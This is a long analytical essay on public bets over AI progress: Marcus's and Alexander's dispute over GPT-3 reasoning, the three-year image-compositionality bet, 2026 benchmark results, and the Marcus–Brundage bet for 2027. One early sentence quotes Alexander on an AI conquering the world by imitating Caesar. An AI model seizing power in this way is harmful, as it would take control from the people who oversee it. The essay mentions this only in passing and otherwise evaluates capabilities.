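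Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that five-year-olds reason worse than adults but are not missing a part of the brain. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only one child, and because a child and a model can get similar scores in different ways.

Alexander's argument from size was stronger. GPT-2 had about a billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. The human brain may have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a figure Alexander himself called irresponsible. He saw no reason to conclude that a brain-sized network would fail if one a thousandth the size of a brain reasons better than one a hundred-thousandth the size. This showed that Marcus had not ruled out success through scaling, though the improvement may level off. Alexander said he was "close to 50-50" on his theory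 of the brain.

He added that the answer might not matter for safety, because an AI that conquered the world by imitating Caesar would have conquered it whether or not it understood anything.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist and Marcus's former mentor, admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a huge network could do. He still thought it was built for the wrong job, because it extends a text, while people use language mainly to express their intentions and recognize those of others.

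### The bet on GPT-4

In his first reply, Marcus had offered to bet that if OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, given unrestricted access. Alexander declined because he too was nearly certain they would succeed.

They disagreed about what the failures would mean. Marcus would have taken them as evidence that GPT-4 had no causal model of the world, while Alexander would have expected fewer of them in the next model. The bet could not distinguish between these views because it counted failures and ignored the number of attempts. If two testers asked 500 questions in a day, they would find about 150 failures in a model that fails 30% of the time, and still about five in one that fails 1% of the time. Marcus also expected fewer "absolute howlers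 per attempt" from GPT-4, so he and Alexander agreed that the failure rate would fall.

The condition about design would also have caused trouble. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its size or architecture.

Alexander offered five forecasts in place of this bet. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus went through each forecast and called his own GPT-4 offer a "sucker bet".

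| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Agreed |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Too vague, since a hybrid might count as deep learning |
| The first AGI descends in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
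| The same, without a shift to symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favors | 66% | At most 20%; accepted as a bet |
| The same, without any major change of approach | 40% | At most 10%; accepted as a bet |

Marcus and Alexander disagreed on the last two forecasts, and the GPT-4 bet had not tested that disagreement. Both men would have expected to profit from an even-money bet on the fourth. On the fifth, Alexander could have staked $100 against $300 from Marcus, and would have needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. But neither essay named stakes or a judge, and nobody can settle either forecast before AGI arrives.

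Marcus also denied claiming to have proved anything. He called the failures of large models "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should try something else. He cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests with 442 authors, which found that some abilities improved with size and others did not. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could handle films and novels much as his first two tests for Musk required.

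### What later models did

The LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 problems from Marcus that GPT-3 had failed. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these problems, and another reader replied that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded versions.

Alexander had expected a model that was larger "but otherwise basically no different" to fix the errors. The errors did become rarer, but by 2025 developers were doing more than making models bigger. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them check their work. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, described them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results. This change did not look much like the symbolic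 hybrid that Marcus had proposed.

Models now score close to the maximum on formal physics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the apparent errors it audited to faults in the tests. Formal physics problems are well posed and have definite answers, so these scores show little about how well models reason about everyday scenes, such as moving a table through a doorway.

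*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2022 dispute. It tests whether models get easy questions right every time, using 136 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has three variants with altered names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered all 544 questions six times, without a calculator, web search or code. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers a question and its three variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in all.

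The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the strict score, where the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92%. Misreading images caused 73% of all wrong answers, and the two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Written reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

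Some of these errors resemble those of 2022. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a riddle whose key detail had been changed or accepted a false premise, much as Imagen had drawn only the familiar rider correctly. Errors about position resemble the earlier ones with stacked cubes but may have a different cause, since a model can understand a question and still misread the picture.

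The pattern of errors mostly favors Alexander. A model that lacked an ability should fail all four versions of a question. When one of the 12 best models made any errors on a question, they were usually on only one version, and the model got the other three right on every attempt. But models from rival companies often failed on the same version, so the errors were not purely random.

The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, but nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts.

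Alexander's second forecast, about beating a ten-year-old at practical reasoning, therefore seems to have come true several years early, at least for questions in text. Marcus would probably still win his GPT-4 bet against a 2026 model, depending on what counts as "lots". GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of attempts wrong, so 500 questions of this kind would produce about 11 failures. Some other leading models give more support to his complaint about reliability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, got 93% of single answers right but only 74% on the strict score.

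## The image bet, June 2022 to June 2025

Vitor, the commenter who disputed Alexander's optimism about DALL-E 2, thought following such instructions was "AI-complete", meaning only an AI about as capable as a person could do it. In June 2022 he and Alexander made a three-year bet, in which Marcus had no part.

### The terms

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprinted what they had agreed. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator of the day, which Alexander could choose. The prompts asked for:

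1. a stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth;
2. an oil painting of a cat in a top hat, with a man looking at it in a factory;
3. digital art of a desert, with a child riding a llama that has a bell on its tail;
4. a 3D render of a fox wearing lipstick, held by an astronaut in space;
5. pixel art of a cathedral, with a farmer inside holding a red basketball.

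The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more pictures got the scene right "in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed about the pictures, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for arguing that scaling works, would decide.

Surge AI's page about the bet lists Alexander's prize as $3,000 without explaining the figure. Surge was responding to a post in which Alexander had quoted the terms without the stakes. The full terms set the stakes at $100, the amount Alexander asked Vitor to pay.

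These rules were strict about each picture but generous about the number of attempts. Let p be the probability that any one picture is right. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is about 65% when p is 10%. If all five prompts were equally hard and every picture independent, such a generator would pass three or more prompts about 77% of the time. Even a generator that got only one picture in 15 right would have an even chance. Vitor therefore needed image generators to go on failing at these scenes nearly every time.

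### Six verdicts on five sets of pictures

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same Imagen pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| Late 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 of 5 | Alexander counted 3, another user 4 |
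| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander first claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. PARTI, another Google model, passed two prompts and got a third right on the 11th picture, one past the limit. Readers complained that the Imagen pictures were not good enough, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had his staff check them.

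Surge first asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. This is a good test because someone who expects a bell on the llama's tail may see one in a smudge. Nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail or that the fox wore lipstick. They thought the raven's key looked like a cane, an umbrella or a donut.

Ten raters then compared each picture with its prompt. Nine accepted the best cat. The raters split five to five on the best llama, because some of them saw a globe where the bell should have been. They rejected every basketball picture because most of the balls looked orange, none of the robots looked like a farmer, and the cathedral was missing. One more vote for the llama would have given Alexander two prompts, but he needed three. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

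Surge also had 20 people compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's. They preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had scored it zero.

The second round was closer. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports that Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, got none of its 50 pictures right. DALL-E 3 got nine cats and two farmers right. The llama never had a bell on its tail, and the raven never had a key. Two of the astronaut pictures came close. People who had not seen the prompt described one as a fox in red lipstick floating in front of an astronaut, and the other as an astronaut holding a fox with its tongue out, or with a cherry at its mouth. A judge who accepted either picture would have ended the bet 17 months early.

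DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 pictures right, or 22%. If those successes had been spread evenly, it would very probably have won. But it drew nearly every cat correctly and failed completely on three other prompts, so extra attempts did not help with those prompts. The result also counted against Alexander's original forecast, in *My Bet*, that DALL-E 3 would solve all of these problems.

In late 2024, Imagen 3 finally drew the llama with a bell on its tail. One user who ran the prompts that December counted four passes, with only the raven wrong. The following summer, Alexander looked at Imagen 3's pictures and counted three, because the fox had no lipstick and the raven scene was not stained glass. Either count met the target, but Alexander had been unable to reach Chen for a ruling and had let the bet continue.

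A reader generated the final set with GPT-4o on 1 June 2025. Every picture was correct on the first attempt, except perhaps the one with the basketball. Gwern was "willing to call the ball 'red'" because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the light when they judge an object's color. Surge's raters had judged orange balls more strictly. This time the ball's color didn't affect the result, because four prompts were enough for Alexander to win.

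Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to allow robots, announced a win, withdrawn it and announced another, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the complaint as fair in *Open Thread 390* and apologized.

Vitor was wrong that the problem was AI-complete, since GPT-4o drew the scenes and was nowhere near as capable as a person in general. Alexander had predicted that it would take a few months, but it took almost three years. The result was poor evidence that size alone had fixed the errors, because GPT-4o was not just a larger DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 was a separate image program that refined random noise into a picture. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o itself, so the same network handled the words and the picture.

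### What forecasters expected for 2023

Alexander's forecasting contest for 2023 included a question on whether Chen would judge that any image model had won the bet by the end of that year. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alexander later gave the prediction-market figure as 62%. Chen's ruling on DALL-E 3 settled the question as "No", and some traders were furious.

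*Who Predicted 2023?* (Alexander 2024) placed Metaculus in the 99.5th percentile of the contest across all 50 questions, so the miss on this question doesn't show that these were generally bad forecasters. Even a good forecaster's 90% predictions should fail one time in ten. The forecasters also had to predict how the judge would rule, as well as how the technology would improve. The Imagen episode had already shown how literally the judge read a prompt, and DALL-E 3 then fell one image short because of the fox.

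### Marcus's objections

Marcus thought the bet measured the wrong thing, whoever won. In September 2022, he wrote that no school exam gives pupils ten attempts at each question, that five questions were too few, and that Alexander had tried several models and emphasized the best one. He counted five models, though Alexander had forgotten to test Midjourney. Marcus recommended Winoground, a test with 1,600 items in which a system has to match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". People scored about 90%, and the models its designers tested did little better than chance.

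The complaint about ten attempts was sound, as the arithmetic above shows. Marcus's comparison with coin tosses was weaker. Five tosses will all come up heads about once in 32 tries, but a program that arranged objects at random would put a bell on a llama's tail much less than half the time, so three real successes would have been hard to dismiss as chance. Winoground was better designed, but it tested how well models interpret pictures, and someone would have had to adapt it to test how well they draw them.

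Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough, and he had indeed denied in his post that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. He was less careful in 2025, when he wrote in the first sentence of his victory post that the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality".

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that image generators had improved. But he accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey, that is, of defending the modest claim that AI could draw certain scenes and then treating as proved the much bolder claim that it had mastered compositionality.

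Marcus also raised the possibility of data contamination. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have added extra examples to fix a known weakness. He said he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 for this reason.

Marcus then tried GPT-4o on new prompts. One asked for a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle still had a wheel. He wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

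He was right about the word "master", but his case for contamination was weak. One of his new prompts described a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene is about as complicated as the five in the bet, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. Alexander also reported that the model succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Training on the published prompts might have helped, but it cannot fully explain the model's success.

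Alexander's victory post also included a prompt that GPT-4o had failed. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. The raven was to hold a key, and the fox was to read a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The model could not get it quite right. Alexander suggested that it was like a person who hears a long instruction once and has to keep it all in mind. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that it would be an odd problem for a system that can access the prompt the whole time.

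Alexander compared the image models' failures to mistakes in arithmetic. AI systems, like people, can often multiply two-digit numbers without writing anything down but fail with longer ones. Marcus had cited almost the same pattern in Google's Minerva as evidence that it had never learned the rule for multiplication. Alexander predicted that the image failures would go away once an AI could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and continue.

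### How to separate memorized answers from general skill

A tester can use new prompts to help decide between these explanations by changing one thing at a time, for example in the prompt for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick.

The tester could keep the arrangement in a published prompt but replace the objects, for example by asking for a diver holding a goat that wears a monocle. A generator that had memorized the published prompts, or been specially trained on them, should do much worse on the new prompt than on the original, while one with a general skill should do about as well on both.

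Next, the tester could swap the roles so that the fox holds the astronaut. A generator that defaults to the most natural arrangement will do well on one version and badly on the other. The tester should use many such pairs, keep them unpublished and allow one attempt at each.

The effect of prompt length is harder to interpret, because small independent errors are enough to make longer prompts fail more often. A generator that gets each detail right 95% of the time, whatever else is in the picture, will draw a scene with three details perfectly about 86% of the time, but one with ten details only about 60% of the time. To support Alexander's theory, the tester would have to show that each detail goes wrong more often when the prompt is longer.

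Marcus's stage prompt was at once long, unpublished and full of deliberately abnormal bodies, so the model could have failed because it had too many details to keep track of just as easily as because it lacked a general rule. His frisbee prompt was more informative because it was new but short.

Researchers have since built a larger test along some of these lines. GenEval, a widely used set of prompts from 2023, had become too easy. Its replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, 100 at each level of complexity from three elements to ten, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which used it partly to reduce the risk of contamination. The new set is already becoming somewhat less useful. *CAST* (2026) found that FLUX.2-dev, a model anyone can download, scored at least 95% on 18.8% of the prompts, and Qwen-Image, a Chinese model, did so on 11.6%.

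### Image generators in 2026

By 2026, inversions like Marcus's horse riding an astronaut were no longer much of an obstacle for image models. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle. The astronaut had toes like a monkey's, but the model had put all the riders in the right order.

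Every model still fails on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts, written with the help of AI and chosen for difficulty. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes the strict test only if it meets every requirement. For most of the difficult requirements, the grading program marks the objects on the picture, checks the marks and then counts or measures. If it cannot find the objects reliably, it leaves the picture out of the score.

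The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed the strict test, overall and in four of the nine categories. "Against common sense" covers scenes such as a football team celebrating because it came last, and "hidden calculation" covers prompts like the one about the dice.

| System | Overall | Against common sense | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
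| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 |

GPT-Image-1 is the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sold to developers. The technology that won the bet with a perfect score therefore passes about one in 20 of these prompts, which supports Marcus's point that five successes did not show mastery. But OpenAI's models have scored higher with every release, and Hu and colleagues chose prompts at the limit of what the best models can do. A person without a ruler or a calculator would also fail many of the prompts.

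When a language model rewrote the prompts to work out the details first, the pass rate on hidden calculations rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The language model might, for example, decide which numbers the 23 dice should show, so that the image model only has to draw them. This is the kind of gain Alexander expected from planning. The score on spatial prompts fell, however. A second rewriting program brought almost no overall improvement, so the gain also depended on which model did the planning.

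GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that placed each object at exact coordinates instead of painting the scene. The pictures were more accurate but less attractive. Marcus could fairly point out that a program is an explicit, symbolic description of a scene, much like the structures he thinks neural networks need. But a large language model wrote the program, and nobody had to build a symbolic system into the model by hand.

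Scores are much higher on more ordinary requests. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four generators on the 48 most complicated descriptions from a collection of real photographs. Nano Banana Pro, which passed only 23.9% of the GenOlympiad prompts, scored 84.8 out of 100, and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Part of the gap comes from partial credit. For example, FLUX.2 got 50 points for a mailbox that had the right address, the right colors and four wheels but lacked the required car shape. The two leaders lost most of their points through miscounts and distorted shapes.

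Image models are still weak at depicting relations between objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) cites public leaderboard scores in which GPT-Image-1 got 84.1 for scenes with several objects but 72.7 for scenes with several relations. Google's original Nano Banana had nearly the same gap.

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that simple scaling cannot close such gaps. They blame training data that almost never state what is absent from a picture, network designs that suit gradual variation better than yes-or-no logic, and tests that reward plausible looks. Marcus's bicycle with no wheels illustrates the first problem. However, the problem has been easier to reduce than their argument might suggest. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) records that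 ChatGPT correctly drew a violin without a bridge in July 2025, after failing all three attempts the previous November.

One failure in the same reruns cannot be explained by an overloaded memory, because the prompt was short. Asked for a coffee cup with many holes, ChatGPT drew a full cup that should have been leaking. After two complaints, it wrote that such a cup could not hold coffee. It had followed the prompt literally, so the mistake was more about physics than the arrangement of parts.

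Marcus's recent examples have a similar problem. In April 2026, his *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* showed that the new generator mislabeled the parts of a bicycle and put impossible brakes on a tandem. He conceded that the average human could not have completed the tandem task either. Such pictures show that a program can draw machines without knowing how they work, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can combine the parts of a sentence. Labeling is still a real weakness, and Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) collected further cases in August, including a faulty map from a presentation that carried an OpenAI watermark.

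### The offer for the end of 2027

Alexander ended his victory post by inviting readers who disagreed with him to bet. Marcus ended his reply by offering to bet that failures of compositionality "evident even to a teenager" would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models. In his published answer, Alexander addressed the charge of contamination but not the offer. Nobody else is known to have accepted it.

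The nearest thing to a wager is a play-money market that Alexander had already opened on Manifold, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to ...*. It resolves "Yes" if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Traders put the chance at 43% in October 2025. The market covers chatbots' answers, not their pictures, and rules out bizarre tricks that exploit how a model processes text.

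With 13 months to go, Marcus's forecast about images is in a strong position. A teenager can see that a compass needle misses the sun, and the best image generator fails about three in four GenOlympiad prompts. A bet on his forecast would still need a number for "easy to find" and a rule about whether the AI may plan the picture or write code first. It also would not test his explanation, because failures at the end of 2027 might come from a limit inherent in language models or from errors that the next model will fix.

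## The Marcus–Brundage bet of December 2024

When Marcus made that offer, he had already signed a bet that falls due on the same date. On 30 December 2024, he and Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October, published it in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Musk had not accepted Marcus's offers, but Brundage accepted this one, and they specified how judges should decide the bet and how much an AI system may cost to run.

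### The terms

Marcus and Brundage agreed that if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If AI systems can perform seven or fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

The two men dropped every task in Marcus's earlier lists that requires physical action, such as the kitchen test he had set Musk. They did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

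Both men must approve the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has tried it, perhaps because nobody would pay for the result. The suggested budget for each task is $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work.

The terms allow some tailoring, since people also need to see films before they can write a good one. But Brundage cannot win with ten completely separate systems, or with one built at great expense for a single task. The judges may also consider how general a successful system is.

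Neither man was necessarily betting on the outcome he hopes for. Brundage expects very rapid progress but thinks there should be "brakes", and Marcus worries about progress outpacing the work of aligning AI with human values.

### What the odds imply

Let p be the probability that Brundage wins. His expected gain in dollars is

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p) = 22,000p − 20,000,

which is zero when p is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even at about 9%, so he could have signed while expecting to lose. He and Brundage added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they said reflected Brundage's strong confidence. The arithmetic supports them. Anyone who gave Marcus a 10% chance and anyone who gave him a 99% chance would both have taken his side.

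The two men also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so neither can profit from being right. The winner chooses where the money goes. The break-even point stays the same. Suppose Brundage would otherwise have given $20,000 to his favorite charity. Under the bet, that charity gets $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses, so it does better on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. But the pledge makes losing less painful, because Marcus may well pick a charity that Brundage also likes. Brundage's agreeing to the bet is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that he was 91% confident than it would be if he stood to lose the money.

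In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At those odds, his expected loss was about $16,300. The site's forecasts for the novel and proof tasks by 2030 were very high, so the low figure probably reflected doubts about the hardest tasks more than about the list as a whole.

The three hardest tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". Even if Brundage wins all seven of the other tasks, he still needs one of these three, and he needs another for each of the seven he loses. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten summed up the bet as requiring a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader of the original post told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, and another asked to join his side even if the target fell to six or seven tasks.

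Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. A lower score would not be strong evidence that it hadn't, because very few people could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. An AI that did only the other seven tasks could still be about as capable as most people, but Brundage would lose the bet.

### How the ten tasks stand

The table applies the bet's own standard, whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, to the position in December 2026.

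| Task | Standing | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film | Turns on the judges | How much a model may miss in the pictures |
| Follow an unseen novel | Looks done | What "reliably" means |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Turns on the judges | Whether the prose matches *The New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game | Turns on the judges | How well a beginner must play |
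| Write legal briefs | Turns on the judges | How many briefs to test |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Turns on the judges | Which kind of program |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Literary quality |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Turns on the judges | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human help is too much |
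| Put written proofs into machine-checkable form | Looks done, pending a formal trial | Which papers to use |

The AI has to follow a mainstream film that it has not seen or read about. It must know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives and the plot twist, and write a summary without spoilers or invented events. Google's February 2024 demonstration of Gemini 1.5 Pro on a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film probably would not qualify, because critics had been writing about that film for a century. Current models are also weakest at interpreting images. Misread images caused most of the best models' errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, and a film contains far more visual detail than a single picture.

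Readers asked Marcus how a machine should answer questions on which people disagree, such as whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. In the comments on the Marcus and Brundage post, Marcus said he would accept "hard to say" followed by considerations on each side. Another reader insisted that the film settles the question, because the killer looks at the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, presumably for blood. That reader would fail any AI that missed the clue. The panel could easily include both someone who agrees with Marcus and someone who agrees with that reader.

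The task about novels is Brundage's safest. Leading models have been able to take in a whole novel at once since about 2024, and they make far fewer mistakes with text than with pictures. One reader suggested giving the AI a new murder mystery and asking who did it and how, which is a good test because it is hard to prepare for and has a definite answer.

**Biographies and obituaries.** Writing these appears to be one of the four tasks that Marcus and Brundage thought one might expect of ordinary adults. Under a later clarification, the length and quality should match obituaries in *The New York Times*, which most adults could not manage. The terms are more lenient on accuracy, forbidding only "obvious" hallucinations that have no basis in reliable sources. A system that checks each statement against a source before printing it could probably meet that condition. The prose is a harder problem,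 and the panel will have to decide how good it must be to count as "engaging".

**Video games.** The AI must learn the basics of "almost any" new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Planned Obsolescence's August scorecard of forecasts made that January, recorded quick progress. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps and months of play. In June another Anthropic model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old would need.

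Both games are more than 20 years old, and many guides to them are online. *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game, is closer to what the bet requires. With software designed for that game, AI agents succeeded in six of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty but in none of 21 runs two levels up. A lenient judge could accept this performance, because someone who often wins at the lowest difficulty has arguably mastered the basics, but a strict judge would object to the special software.

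**Legal briefs** must be cogent and persuasive and contain no invented cases. The condition about cases stems from incidents such as one in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. It is the easiest condition to enforce, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database. Persuasiveness depends on seeing which facts matter, and the commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that AI was poor at this and overlooked relevant lines of inquiry.

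The terms do not specify how many briefs the AI must write. A reader of the original post warned that anybody can produce one clean brief by luck. If a system invents a case in 2% of its briefs, it will pass a test of one brief 98% of the time but a test of 20 briefs only about 67%.

Marcus reused the coding test he had set for Musk, which asks for more than 10,000 lines of reliably bug-free code. A reader pointed out that line count is a poor measure of difficulty, since an operating system's core is much harder to write than a blogging site of the same length.

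AI still seems to fall short on ordinary software. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to copy the interactive web page for a complex economic model. The page worked, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts for the researcher to use. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October Ars Technica report on a study that found human review absorbed the time coding agents saved. Reviewers would have less to do if the code were reliably free of bugs.

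One unusual piece of evidence supports Brundage. In 2026, Claude wrote two mathematical proofs in Lean, each a program of more than 10 million lines, and a checker verified every step. Marcus could answer that Lean gives the AI immediate feedback on whether a step is valid, while a non-expert who wants a booking system has no such checker for whether the software is correct.

AI must write the books and screenplays with little or no human involvement. Planned Obsolescence predicted that by August AI could probably make a simple story game as good as the worst ones on sale, but nothing close to the best. It also remarked on "how poor AI agents' writing still is". Non-fiction poses a practical obstacle as well, because prize-winning books often rely on years of interviews and archival work.

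The bet requires only work of prize-winning caliber, so nobody has to publish the book or film the screenplay. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with prize-winning human ones and asking judges to sort them. That would remove prejudice against machines, but mistaking an AI text for a human one doesn't show that it deserves a prize. The panel would do better to have several critics read each work in full and compare it with recent finalists.

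### Turning written proofs into code that a machine can check

The tenth task originally covered "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature". A typical research paper relies on results from other papers, which rely on still others, and many of these results are not yet in any formal library. An AI might therefore have to translate decades of mathematics before it could start on the paper itself.

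Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, objected to the structure of the challenge. After he talked with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the challenge. The AI now gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must succeed on all of them. The proofs may cite only theorems and definitions that formal libraries contain, or that the AI can trace back to such libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The published terms list the page limit as "N [TBA]".

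The amendment made each paper easier but required the AI to succeed on all 20. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers has about a 36% chance of doing so. For a 90% chance, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per paper.

In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model translated Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, a harder task than any single paper in that test. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians had spent years trying to translate it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days and worked largely on its own, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

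Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to do the same since 2024, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He explained that Claude had followed a 1995 written account of the proof, while his own team was formalizing a more modern one. Claude therefore did the kind of work the task describes, converting a human argument into a checkable one, and also had to build several large theories that the argument needed. The theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

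This makes it very likely that AI can do what the task was meant to measure. A trial could still go wrong in two ways. First, published proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Nobody can turn a faulty step into valid code without repairing it, so the judges would have to decide whether a repaired proof counts. Second, a checker can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

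In the meantime, Litt conceded his own bet in August 2026 over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### Whether the 2026 mathematics counts as a discovery

The discovery task requires a result of Nobel caliber, produced "with little or no human involvement". Both conditions are hard to apply. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that AI can meet them, but the amount of human involvement in those results varied widely.

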